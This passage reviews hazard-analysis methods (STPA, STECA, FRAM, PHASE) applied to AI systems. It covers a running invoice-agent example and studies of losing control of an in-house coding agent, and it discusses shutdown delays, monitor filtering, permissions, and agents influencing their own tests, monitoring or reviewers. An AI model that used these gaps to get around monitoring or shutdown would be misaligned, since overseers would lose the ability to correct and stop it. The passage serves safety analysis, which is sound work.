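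The scenario leads to a safety requirement: *the firm must not pay into a new or changed account until someone has confirmed it against a source the agent cannot alter.* Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution this early, because a better one may turn up. The firm could meet the requirement by phoning the supplier or by asking the bank for the name on the account. It can test the requirement by putting a wrong account on the list and seeing whether the payment stops.

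### Why STPA leaves out probabilities

By design, STPA's four steps don't estimate how likely a scenario is. Analysts can still rank their findings by severity, because each one traces back to a loss.

One of Leveson's reasons is that engineers make most of the decisions that affect safety at the concept stage, before there is a detailed design to base calculations on. Another, given in the 2026 paper, is that software usually contributes to a loss by doing exactly what its developers intended, in a situation where that is unsafe. The paper therefore defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. Leveson and Thomas also cite the lithium-ion batteries on an airliner. The manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

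People are also poor judges of likelihood, as Leveson argued in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* in 2019. If they cannot easily think of how something could happen, they tend to conclude that it won't. The official risk assessment for an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, because the hardware had backups and the developers had followed a rigorous process. Backups do not help against a design error that every copy shares, as on Ariane 5. An STPA of the helicopter found realistic scenarios for all the failures that the assessment had rated improbable.

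In another case, a new naval vessel entered service even though an STPA had pointed to problems with its positioning system. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine, and Leveson says the collision sounds like one of the scenarios in the analysis. Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from projects that Leveson's own group worked on. It also doesn't include how many of the scenarios never happened, which a manager would want to know before acting on all of them.

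### The reply from people who have to set priorities

An STPA can produce more findings than a project can handle at once. El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025) found 318 unsafe control actions when they analysed the operation of electric air taxis in *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*. They accept that all 318 matter, but argue that developers need to know which to deal with first. They scored each one for the severity of the worst loss it could cause and for the influence of the controller responsible. Experts then rated how critical, controllable and detectable it was. The researchers varied the ratings at random in a simulation to show how much the ranking depended on them. They ranked 110 of the unsafe control actions as high priority.

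This makes the list more manageable, but the scores depend on debatable judgements. Regulators and companies agreed on a severity scale from 1 to 20, on which minor injuries get 10 points and a serious loss of customer satisfaction gets 12. The simulation can show that a ranking is sensitive to disagreement among experts, but it cannot correct a mistake they all share. El Badaoui and colleagues also rank the unsafe control actions before anyone writes the loss scenarios. If Leveson is right that people underrate events they cannot explain, experts may score some of these actions too low at this stage.

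Analysts can save work without estimating likelihood. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests drawing the full control structure but then analyzing only the unsafe control actions that could lead to one chosen loss. Leveson has proposed replacing likelihood in the usual severity-likelihood table with the strength of the potential controls.

Neither would settle every decision for the invoice firm. Suppose it changes 3,000 supplier entries a year and needs ten minutes to confirm each one. The new requirement would then take 500 hours of work a year, and the manager would reasonably ask how much money it is likely to save. The firm can measure part of the answer. The agent may make the same mistake every time it sees a certain invoice layout, but the firm can still count how often such invoices arrive. The resulting error rate is useful as long as the invoices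 stay similar. But the firm could not have learned from that rate that the three checks depend on one list, so it makes sense to look for the scenarios first and then estimate rates where there is something to count.

### Dobbe's case for system safety in AI

Dobbe takes seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) and applies them to AI. The first is that a reliable model is neither sufficient nor always necessary for safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) adds an example of each. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still be used to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but aviation copes because crews receive new measurements and train for sudden changes.

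A Dutch scandal over childcare benefits shows what the control view adds. Authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly because of a system that classified people by risk. Many families fell deep into debt, and some had to sell their homes. In Dobbe's analysis, the system used illegitimate inputs, and its model of the process did not include what a false accusation does to a family. If it had, the designers could have written constraints to protect people from such accusations, including a proper way to contest them. A more accurate classifier would have led to fewer false accusations, but the families still wrongly accused would have needed the same protection.

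Dobbe also borrows Leveson's "curse of flexibility". Materials limit what a machine can do, but developers can keep adding functions and patches to software until nobody understands what it should or should not do. Dobbe sees generative AI as the extreme case and calls safe general-purpose AI an "oxymoron". For many safety-critical uses, Dobbe would prefer simpler models or no AI at all.

This last step goes further than the argument supports. If aviation can be safe with unreliable forecasts, a firm may also be able to use an unpredictable language model safely, provided the rest of the system keeps its errors from causing harm. Dobbe allows for this, but warns that it would be naive to expect the methods to transfer easily. The flexibility of AI makes it hard to write down an adequate process model.

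### The disasters behind *Unsafe at any AUC*

The title of the July 2026 paper by Kroll and colleagues refers to Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the 1965 book that blamed car makers for dangers they had attributed to drivers and roads. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model sorts cases into categories. Kroll and colleagues argue that a system that causes harm is unsafe however well it scores, and that AI developers are repeating organisational mistakes that investigators have documented for decades.

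Several of its cases concern information that was available but did not affect decisions. Before the Challenger launch in 1986, engineers warned repeatedly about launching in the cold, but the launch went ahead because of pressure at NASA and its contractor. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings, and the risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on those bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank. In STAMP's terms, the bank had useful feedback and altered its process model to avoid acting on it.

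Other cases involve haste. At Chernobyl, operators delayed a safety test until late at night so the reactor could keep supplying factories trying to meet their quotas, and the late shift did not recognise that the reactor was in a dangerous state. The US Navy shortened the overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion* to get it back to sea sooner, but this case is weaker evidence because the naval inquiry could not establish why the submarine sank in 1968.

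The remaining cases show how blame falls on the last person in the loop. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman crossing the road with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who was a poor safeguard from the start because people who only watch a machine tend to lose attention. Investigators treated the pilots of Air France flight 447 as the main cause of its crash, although the interaction between crew and automation was central to it. Similarly, if the invoice clerk approved a wrong payment, the records would show the approval, but it would take some effort to discover that the clerk had no independent way to check the account.

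All these cases ended badly, but many organisations rush their work and discourage bad news without suffering a disaster. The cases therefore cannot show how much either habit raises the risk. They are better evidence that testing the components would not have been enough.

Kroll and colleagues describe one practice that makes warnings harder to ignore. At large technology companies, managers agree in advance how much downtime an online service may have. Once the service has used up this allowance, the company holds back new features. Managers can overrule this, but they have to explain why afterwards. The practice works partly because downtime costs the company money. Where the harm is to other people, Kroll and colleagues expect that regulation would have to put pressure on the company.

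They recommend STAMP as a starting point for AI, but leave open whether its tools need to change for systems that learn from examples instead of following written procedures. They also worry that people will take a completed analysis as proof of safety. The sociologist Charles Perrow raised an older objection, that extra controls make a system more complex and can therefore cause accidents of their own. Leveson answers, and Kroll and colleagues agree, that engineers should derive each new control from a model of the whole system and check it against that model. For the invoice firm, this means adding the confirmation calls to the control structure and repeating the third step, since a clerk who has to make the calls on the last day of the month has less time to read the other payments.

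## What has STPA found in AI systems, and what had to be adapted?

Kroll and colleagues left open whether Leveson's methods need to change for systems that learn from examples. Several teams have tried STPA on such systems, but Carlucci and colleagues note that analysts have only recently begun to use it on the most advanced ones. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024; revised 2026) covers the widest range, with three very different kinds of machine learning.

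### Three systems and nine control diagrams

Rismani, who also led the interview study on FMEA and STPA, carried out the analyses. For each system, Rismani drew three boundaries around different stages of its development and use, and made a control diagram for each boundary. Each stage of the analysis of image tools took 10 to 12 hours.

One of the systems warns of late-onset sepsis in pre-term infants at a Dutch hospital. The illness begins after the first week of life, resembles other conditions, and often shows up in laboratory tests only when it is well advanced. Clinicians therefore prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, which carries risks. A linear model estimates each infant's risk of sepsis so that clinicians can test and treat sooner. At the time of the study, the model was running in the background and nobody acted on its output. Rismani studied the system through published articles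 and conversations with two people who had helped to build it.

The analysis found 33 unsafe control actions, 9 in collecting and processing data, 12 in developing the model and 12 in clinical use. One hazard is that the training data include measurements that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis. A model trained on them could learn to recognise the physician's suspicion, which would make it useless as an early warning. In one ward scenario, the system raises so many false alarms that clinicians ignore them or switch them off, and then miss a real case.

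Another system is an experimental artificial pancreas for people with diabetes. A sensor measures the patient's glucose, a program chooses the dose of insulin, and a pump delivers it. The program uses reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Rismani worked on the analysis with two reinforcement learning experts, meeting every two weeks from February to August 2023. For the device in operation, they found 17 unsafe control actions and seven loss scenarios, most of them technical. In one scenario, the sensor gives a wrong reading and the program orders the wrong dose. The diagram shows no direct route from the patient to the program or the pump, so a patient who feels unwell has no way to correct the dose.

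In the remaining case, a filmmaker uses a text-to-image tool, which produces pictures from written descriptions, to make a storyboard for a client. The information came from eight interviews, a workshop with 15 participants, and public documentation of how developers prepare training data. Rismani found 22 unsafe control actions in preparing the data, 16 in combining the image model with its filters, and 9 in the filmmaker's use of the tool.

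Many of these scenarios start with two teams that fail to coordinate. In one, the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements has too many reviews to do and delivers its filtering rules late. The product team has a deadline, so it uses old filters, and harmful pictures end up in the training data. An analyst who examined only the finished model might detect the harmful pictures but would not learn why they were there.

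### What the PHASE guideline keeps and changes

Rismani and colleagues turned this experience into a guideline called PHASE (process-oriented hazard analysis for AI systems), which keeps the four steps of STPA and explains how to interpret them for machine learning. The search for unsafe control actions needed the least change. The same four types still apply, although whether an action is unsafe depends more often on its social setting than on its exact timing. Most of the usual loss scenarios, including missing feedback and wrong process models, also carried over.

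The opening step changed more. In PHASE, analysts ask who has a stake in the system and what they value, and count the loss of privacy, justice or creativity alongside injury and lost money. They also draw the system boundary around the work of developing or using the model. Developers choose the data and the design, but they can't see or directly set what the model learns, so a boundary around the model alone would contain little that anyone controls.

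Image tools pose a further difficulty because they can produce almost anything. "Use of the tool" was too vague a boundary for the analysts to tell which hazards anyone could control, so they narrowed it to making and publishing a single storyboard. In that process, people still choose the prompts, set the filters and decide whether to publish.

PHASE allows the same component to have different roles in the control diagram. A sepsis alarm is feedback to physicians if they are free to ignore it, but it is a control action if the hospital requires them to act on it, which puts the warning system above them in the hierarchy. The model is identical in both cases, but a false alarm has much more influence in the second.

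PHASE also adds loss scenarios for uncertain capabilities. After retraining, an update or a new use, a model may do things its safeguards were not meant for. The catalyst at Moerdijk and the reused navigation software on Ariane 5 are older examples of the same problem, so Rismani and colleagues' claim that these scenarios are unique to AI seems too strong. AI probably differs more in how quickly such changes can happen, since a supplier can replace the model behind an invoice agent overnight.

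### How well the three cases support the claims

Rismani and colleagues claim that PHASE helps analysts find hazards that arise across the whole system, account for social factors, trace a harm to the people who could prevent it, and track new hazards as the system changes.

The cases support the claim about tracing fairly well, because a reader can follow the links in the diagrams from an error to its possible causes. If a physician misdiagnoses an infant, for example, those causes include a gap in the training data, a weakness in the model and the physician misunderstanding the alarm. The examples also include hazards that testing the model alone would miss.

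The evidence on social factors is more mixed. In the analysis of the insulin device in operation, none of the 17 unsafe control actions was directly connected to social or ethical risks. The storyboard analysis found many such risks, but artists and developers had described what they valued, so the list of losses included creativity and diversity from the start. Analysts using PHASE seem to follow up a social concern once someone has raised it. Rismani and colleagues concede that the method can't force analysts to be thorough.

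The claim about tracking changes has the least evidence, because each case describes a system at only one point in time, and two of the three systems were not yet in ordinary use.

A more general weakness is that the same people carried out the analyses, wrote the guideline and judged its benefits. They checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, but no other team analysed the same systems independently. The storyboard analysis followed the original STPA procedure unchanged, so it is better evidence for STPA than for PHASE, which came out of that analysis. The trials of PHASE itself took place in a graduate course and in workshops, and mainly served to improve the instructions. A stronger test would give one system to several teams, some with PHASE and some with only the standard handbook, and compare their lists. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts work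 on the same case and compare results, because the outcome depends on who does the analysis.

They also acknowledge that diagrams of control and feedback poorly represent people who make decisions together. This matters for their own findings because the two teams in the storyboard case were colleagues who needed information from each other, and neither was simply in charge.

### Looking inside the model, or testing it from outside

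PHASE treats the model as something nobody can usefully take apart, whereas *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treats it as something that can be broken down and analysed. Its method has much in common with HILLS, the layered HAZOP for machine learning, which Qi also led. Qi's team reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, most often self-driving vehicles. Only two of the papers covered development as well as operation, and none looked at anything smaller than a whole component.

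DeepSTPA extends the control diagram with control loops for preparing data, training, evaluation and deployment, and it also represents the layers inside the model. The main example is a car's emergency brake, controlled by a program trained in simulation with reinforcement learning. An ordinary STPA can find that the program might not send the right braking signal. With DeepSTPA, the analysts traced this to possible causes in development, such as a developer who left secondary goals out of the reward. Inside the model, they found that a layer's settings might be too coarse to pick up enough information from its input. The suggested remedies include more varied training data.

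Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive and ordinary STPA as partial, but they also rate DeepSTPA as slower, costlier and more difficult. These ratings are their own judgement, and they compared their analysis with another group's analysis of a more basic braking system. A larger diagram would have produced more findings in any case.

The development loops seem to be the stronger part of the idea. A developer gives instructions to a training process and gets results back, which is control in the ordinary sense, but the settings of a layer don't instruct anything. An experienced engineer might also try the suggested remedies without an STPA, and the same analysis would be hard to do for a large language model, whose functions have no clear boundaries.

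Engineers can also look for loss scenarios by experiment. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, do this for a simulated delivery drone in a forest. They define losses and hazards as usual, including the hazard that the drone comes within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. They then divide the flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and list the ways the drone's actions could be unsafe in each. They vary the conditions, for example by adding sensor noise, delays or wind of up to 40 miles an hour, and look for patterns in the flights that go wrong. They use the results to retrain the drone or to limit when it may fly.

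This gives engineers an estimate of how often a scenario occurs, which STPA normally leaves out. But they will find failures only under conditions they thought to vary, and Senczyszyn and colleagues say the method offers no formal guarantee. The analysis also focuses on the drone, so it would probably miss a problem like the late filtering rules in the storyboard case.

### Agents that use tools

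*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to the invoice agent. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and can list events, change them and send emails. The user adds a private medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent emails the user's colleagues to explain, mentioning what the appointment is for. There is no attacker, and the calendar and email system both work properly.

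Doshi and colleagues use a shortened form of STPA. They list the people affected, including the user's colleagues, and ask what each of them values. They turn each value into a loss, look for behaviour that could cause it, and write a requirement. In their example, notification emails must leave out private information unless the user has authorised it. They then rewrite the requirement as an exact rule about which data may go into which tool. Software outside the agent is meant to check every tool call against such rules, then allow the call, block it or ask the user. Other rules require an action, such as notifying everyone at a meeting after moving it.

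To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues built a logical model of the agent and its tools and had a program search it for sequences of actions that break the rules. The program quickly found leaks of private data when the model had no safeguards, but found none once they were added. The agent could still move meetings and send emails with the safeguards in place. The search covered only sequences up to a certain length, and it tested a model rather than a working product. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, because the software can't protect an appointment that nobody has marked as private.

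The invoice firm could treat its own requirement in the same way. After any change to a supplier's bank details, the payment software would block payments to that supplier until it had a record of confirmation. The agent must not be able to create that record.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of AI-assisted safety tools, which can have hazards of their own. The controllers include the language model, the software that validates its work and an on-call engineer. Among the hazards are an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed with errors still unresolved. A better language model would not remove either hazard, because both come from the software around it.

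### Prompts for loss of control

Other researchers have used STPA to study *loss of control*, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. In 2025 Simon Mylius applied the method to an AI agent working inside an AI company and found human, organisational and technical causes, some of which a less structured analysis might have missed.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a table of prompts to help analysts think of causes when they write loss scenarios, much as a HAZOP team uses guide words. The table is based on a simple control loop in which people oversee a system that contains an AI. The prompts cover ways the AI could make each part of the loop work less well: the overseers' way of choosing actions, their process model, the system they oversee, and the channels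 that carry commands and feedback.

Put as questions, some of the prompts would be:

- Would the overseers hesitate to switch the AI off because the organisation depends on it?
- Is the AI more capable than they believe, so that their safeguards suit a weaker system?
- Does it act so fast that they have to predict what it will do instead of reacting?

The question about dependence is useful for the invoice firm. Suppose the firm moved most of its clerks to other jobs after installing the agent. The manager later hears of several wrong payments but lets the agent run, because stopping it would leave suppliers unpaid for weeks. An ordinary STPA would list "manager does not stop the agent" as an unsafe control action, but the team might explain it only by missing information. The question can help the team see that the manager could know about the problem and still not act. One remedy would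 be to keep enough trained staff to process urgent invoices by hand.

Barrett and colleagues try the prompts on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag bomb threats. Human overseers check samples of the flagged and unflagged messages. In one scenario, the suspects adopt new coded language and the overseers decide to update the agent, but threats go unflagged while the update is tested and approved. In another, someone adds a new term to the agent's instructions, which unexpectedly makes it less accurate overall. Barrett and colleagues found the framework straightforward to apply, but they had written it themselves, so their experience is weak evidence of how easily other analysts could use it.

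Barrett and colleagues don't claim that this is the best framework or that the table is complete, and they leave open whether it would suit far more capable AI. It covers only the period when a system is in operation, so a flaw from training appears only through its later effects. It also covers only human overseers with one system below them. Groups of interacting agents, AI systems that supervise other systems, and the managers and regulators above the overseers would all need further tables. At the invoice firm, the prompts would fit the manager's oversight of the agent, but not a fraud filter that used AI to decide which payments to stop.

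## What do STECA, STPA and FRAM each find in the same AI deployment?

Most hazard analyses of AI apply one method to one system, so it is hard to tell what another method would have added. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods to the same coding agent inside a generic AI company. They used STPA; STECA, a relative of STPA for systems that may exist only as a written description; and FRAM, which analysts use to trace how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause harm.

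### What it means to lose control of a coding agent

The agent can change the company's code and infrastructure, and possibly the systems that train and test AI models. Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop such changes in time to prevent serious harm. Ordinary bugs and security breaches count only if they could contribute to that state. Under this definition, control can be lost temporarily and without the AI resisting anyone. For example, if a change will do serious damage within an hour and the company needs two hours to reverse it, the company has lost control of that change.

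Five of the six losses in the study would be on most companies' lists: intellectual property, ethical and safety standards, reputation, revenue and legal standing. The other is human control over the company's own infrastructure or code. The company already has reasonable safeguards. AI monitors examine the agent's sessions, people review its code before it joins the shared codebase, and at least some agents work in a sandbox. The analysts wanted to know what could still go wrong, and they began with eight hazards:

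- The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
- The company adopts the agent's work without an effective independent check.
- Important monitoring data reaches people only after automated tools have filtered it.
- The safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy.
- The agent's task goes beyond what the company has validated it for.
- The agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and step in.
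- The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to judge whether it is safe.
- The company depends on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version.

The hazard about monitoring data seems to be present from the start, because automated tools at the company described filter and summarise the alerts before a small team reads a few dozen a week. That makes it a little like "aircraft in flight", which is a normal condition rather than a hazard. Naming the kinds of data that people must be able to see unfiltered would be more useful.

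Carlucci and colleagues decided against estimating probabilities, although other researchers have done so for cyberattacks. Nobody has a standard way to break loss of control into measurable steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of a model's inclination to misbehave are still immature. Carlucci and colleagues also set aside the older methods. They argue that fault trees and bow-ties trace harm to failed parts and need a clear unwanted event, whereas a company could lose control gradually. They add that HAZOP needs process steps with a well-defined purpose, and that FMEA deals with components one at a time.

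The point about gradual loss is good. The others are less convincing, because a fault tree can include parts that work normally, and a HAZOP of the invoice agent can find the same weak point as an STPA. The study did not test the older methods on the coding agent, so it cannot show that they would have found less.

### STECA: looking for gaps in a written plan

Fleming (2015) introduced STECA (system-theoretic early concept analysis) in *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Leveson. The method is for projects that are too early in development for STPA. These projects have no engineering requirements and little design detail, only a *concept of operations*, a document that describes in ordinary language who will run the system and how. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and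 Leveson, 2015) cites a 1984 estimate that 70 to 80% of the decisions affecting safety are made at this stage.

The analysts go through the document passage by passage. For each person, organisation or device, they ask whether it gives commands, carries them out, is the thing under control, or reports back. They assemble the answers into control loops and then check three things:

- Is someone responsible for preventing each hazard, and do any of that person's other goals conflict with this?
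- Does every controller have a goal, a way to act and a way to find out what happened?
- If several controllers can affect the same thing, could they give it inconsistent commands?

Fleming and Leveson demonstrate the method on an American plan for air traffic in which every aircraft follows an agreed path through space and time. The plan makes air traffic controllers responsible for keeping aircraft on their paths and apart from each other. These goals conflict if one aircraft has strayed and another is now close to the path it left, because sending the first aircraft back could cause a collision. The analysis therefore led to a requirement that separation take priority, both in procedures and in how prominently the controller's screen shows each alert. The third check revealed that an airline's dispatchers and air traffic control could both send a new path to the same aircraft. One remedy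 is to forbid them from negotiating with the aircraft at the same time.

An earlier hazard analysis of the same plan listed "human error" as a cause, which doesn't tell a designer what to change. But Fleming and Leveson chose which entries to compare, so the contrast may be sharper than a comparison of the full analyses would show.

Suppose the invoice firm's plan for the agent includes "regular reviews of the approval threshold". A STECA team would ask who does the reviews, what information the reviewers have, and whether they can change the threshold. If the plan doesn't specify this, the team records a gap.

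### Controls that nobody publicly owns

AI companies do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their generic company. They used safety frameworks and risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with laws such as California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced AI. They then made a table of 21 control relationships. Each row gives a controller, its control action, the thing it controls and the feedback it receives. Where the documents lacked an entry, they wrote "absent" instead of guessing.

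They found about 50 gaps. The documents are fairly detailed about monitoring, sandboxes and code review, so the gaps there mostly concern whether a safeguard is fast or large enough. For example, about 30 minutes can pass before a person looks at an alert, and the documents do not establish that this is fast enough given how quickly the agent acts. The documents give much less detail about who makes the rules and who coordinates the work.

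Four control actions have no named owner: maintaining the policy on what the agent may access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting a model that people no longer trust, and reporting incidents to the regulator. California law requires the risk assessment and the incident reports, so outsiders might reasonably expect to learn who is responsible for them.

The documents also describe a mechanism that allows some commands and blocks others, but not who decides which commands to allow. Nor do they identify who sets the rules for access controls, sandboxes and the automatic tests for security-relevant code. If nobody has the job of reviewing the rules as a whole, a company could approve a hundred small exceptions, each sensible on its own, without noticing their combined effect. Code reviewers would not catch this because they look at one change at a time.

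The documents also do not clearly give anyone the authority to pull back a model that is already in use. They mention a power to pause or restrict a model if confidence in it drops, but do not assign it to anyone. By contrast, an executive safety officer may authorise temporary internal use before a full audit is complete. Carlucci and colleagues somewhat overstate this asymmetry between expanding and reducing a model's use, because the same officer can also restrict the scope of deployment as part of decisions about scaling, according to another row of their table. The table lists no feedback for either of the officer's decisions, so it is unclear how the officer would learn that one of them had been a mistake.

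These are all gaps in the public record, and a company may well have given someone the job without announcing it. Using a generic company can also hide gaps, because one company's document can fill a gap that another company might still have. For example, the generic company has an executive safety officer partly because Anthropic describes such a post, whereas the study's list for OpenAI has an advisory group and a board committee.

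Carlucci and colleagues also designed a second pass to check the resulting requirements against research, investigative reporting and whistleblowers' accounts. It would classify each requirement as supported by evidence, violated or unknown. They don't report how many requirements fell into each category, so the paper shows what the documents leave out but not how often practice falls short of the requirements.

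The public record has also grown. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in late May, explains how the company's practices fit the Californian and European rules. The study does not list it as a source. The framework also applies to some internal uses of OpenAI's models, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from research through internal use to public release. A repeat of the analysis should start with these documents, since some of the 50 gaps may have closed.

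### STPA: a shutdown order that comes too late

Carlucci and colleagues used a much simpler control structure for the STPA. A safety team and a software engineer oversee the agent, which changes the codebase. The engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or shut it down. The safety team can also shut it down, or replace its output with a response from a more trusted model.

In one unsafe control action, the safety team is right to shut down the agent and the shutdown works, but it comes too late, after the agent has produced something harmful. The analysts trace the delay to two main causes. The team may see the problem in time but have to go through a slow procedure before it is allowed to act, or the warning may sit in a queue or get lost on its way to the team.

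These causes need different remedies. Suppose harmful code goes live 10 minutes after the agent writes it. A warning takes 30 minutes to reach the safety team, which then needs 20 minutes to get permission for a shutdown. If the company lets the team act without permission, the shutdown order still comes 20 minutes too late. If it delivers warnings instantly but keeps the permission step, the order comes 10 minutes too late. The company has to fix both delays or hold the code back until someone has reviewed it.

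In another of the study's scenarios, automated systems have already picked up the harmful output by the time the order to stop the agent arrives. Stopping the agent would no longer stop the damage, so the company would also need a way to find and reverse everything that depended on the output.

A system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* addresses part of this problem. It connects to the jobs that run models across the company's research infrastructure and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also halts the output if the system itself goes down. This is fast, but both main causes in the STPA occur before the decision. In the invented timeline, 50 minutes would still pass before anyone decided to intervene. The time from the first sign of trouble to the halt would be a better measure of whether people can intervene in time.

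The choice of hazards for this example shows how much the results depend on the analysts. Carlucci and colleagues link the late shutdown to excessive permissions, a lack of independent checks and mismatched safeguards, but not to the hazard that the agent works faster than its overseers can step in, which seems the most obvious match. They acknowledge that other analysts using the same documents would plausibly produce a different control structure and different hazards.

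A language model drafted about 250 loss scenarios. The analysts checked these but found them too specific to be useful, so they had another instance of the model group them into about 30 general types. They did not rank the types because that would need data on how often things go wrong and how badly, which only the companies have. Leaving the types unranked is more honest than inventing numbers, but it gives a company a long list and no advice on where to start.

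### FRAM: how ordinary variation adds up

FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, explains failure differently. Its creator, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, argues that success and failure come from the same source. Hollnagel (2018), in *A brief Guide on how to use the FRAM*, points out that instructions never cover everything and that people rarely have all the time or information they would like, so they adjust how they work. A clerk with hundreds of payments to approve, for example, spends less time on familiar suppliers. This usually helps the firm get its suppliers paid, but it sometimes lets a wrong payment through. Analysts using FRAM first learn how the work normally succeeds, and only then look for ways it could fail.

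FRAM takes the term "resonance" from physics, where small, well-timed pushes can make a swing or a bridge move a great deal. *Functional resonance* is a noticeable effect that arises when ordinary variations in several activities coincide, although each variation is too small to count as a failure. Variations can also cancel out, as when a careful colleague makes up for a hurried one.

The first of the method's four steps is to list the activities, which Hollnagel calls functions, and describe each by up to six aspects. For the clerk's approval of a payment they might be:

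| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | A proposed payment that has passed the fraud filter |
| Output | What it produces | An approved or rejected payment |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The invoice is on file |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up along the way | The supplier list and the clerk's attention |
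| Control | What regulates it | The firm's approval rules |
| Time | Deadlines, durations and the order of events | The payment is due today |

Two functions are *coupled* if the output of one is an aspect of the other. Hollnagel illustrates this with the instructions for a cup of instant noodles. Opening the lid produces a half-open lid, which is a precondition for pouring in the water. The next function, waiting, has a time of two to three minutes, but no other function on the list produces that figure, so the analysts can tell they have left out a function, namely reading the instructions. They could keep adding functions forever, so they treat some as *background functions*, which they assume will stay constant during the work.

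In the second step, the analysts describe how each output can vary. It can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. An output is "acceptable" if the next person can use it but has to make some adjustment. In the third step, the analysts follow the couplings to see where variations could reinforce each other. Finally, they recommend ways to monitor the variation, dampen it where it does harm and encourage it where it helps.

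Suppose several suppliers send their invoices late, on the last day of the month. The agent's notes on unusual payments are a little vaguer than normal, the manager has raised the threshold slightly to avoid a backlog, and the clerk is working quickly. Nobody would report any of this as a fault, but the clerk approves a payment to the wrong payee that would have looked odd on a quiet day with a clearer note. An FMEA would have no failed part to start from. The firm's STPA table would list the wrong approval but might not show how four tolerable conditions combined to produce it.

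By default, FRAM analysts assume that technology varies little, that people vary quickly and widely, and that organisations change slowly but can change a lot. Carlucci and colleagues had to drop the assumption about technology. A coding agent's work varies about as much as a person's, depending on the wording of a request and the code it happens to read, but the agent works at machine speed. They suggest that FRAM may need a new category for such functions.

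### Four ways that sound controls could wear down

The FRAM model of the AI company has four main functions. A developer uses the agent to write software; the agent writes and runs code; automated tests and a human reviewer determine whether the code joins the codebase; and a monitoring team examines the agent's sessions. Two background functions provide the computing infrastructure and set the company's policies and permissions.

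The policies influence all four main functions at once. The reviewer has to combine information from the developer, the agent, the policies and the monitors into one decision to accept or reject. The monitors' risk score may arrive after that decision, because monitoring happens after a session ends. The analysts derived four patterns from these features.

In the first pattern, the company's controls are supposed to back each other up, but they all weaken together. Over several months, staff grant exceptions to the permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressure to work faster and deal with fewer false alarms.

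The invoice firm shows how much this can matter. Suppose its three checks are independent, but months of pressure raise each one's miss rate from 10% to 20%. The estimate of 2 wrong payments a year then becomes:

200,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 16

Each check misses only twice as many errors as before, but the firm makes eight times as many wrong payments. A manager who looked at one check alone could easily underestimate the change.

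The second pattern is a sudden mismatch after a model upgrade, when the agent's behaviour changes but the monitors and review rules still suit the old model. This danger is realistic but fits FRAM poorly, because it comes from one large change rather than many small ones. It also adds little to the hazard of mismatched safeguards, which the analysts had already listed. The PHASE guideline includes much the same scenario.

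In the third pattern, the agent writes code, a reviewer accepts it, and the agent later uses that code as a guide to its next task. As the cycle repeats, the codebase fills up with the agent's own tests, documentation and habits. If the agent has a consistent bias, such as rarely testing how a program handles bad input, the bias becomes part of the standard that people and tools use to judge its later work. This can happen without anyone weakening a control. The same thing could happen at the invoice firm if the fraud filter learned what a normal payment looks like from payments the agent had proposed. The filter would begin to treat an error as normal if it got through often enough.

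In the fourth pattern, the agent's explanation influences the person who is supposed to check its work. The agent provides a clear account of what its code does, and a reviewer who reads that account first tends to confirm that the code matches it instead of asking what else the code might do. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this affects careful reviewers as well as hurried ones, so giving people more time would not be enough. A company could ask reviewers to assess the code before reading the explanation, although this would slow them down.

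The analysts also discarded two patterns. The first, information leaking out as a side effect of the agent's work, was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The second, a gradual decline in the software behind the controls, turned out to be an ordinary software maintenance problem. Ruling these out matters because a list of every plausible scenario would not help much in deciding what to worry about.

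### How much the three sets of findings support each other

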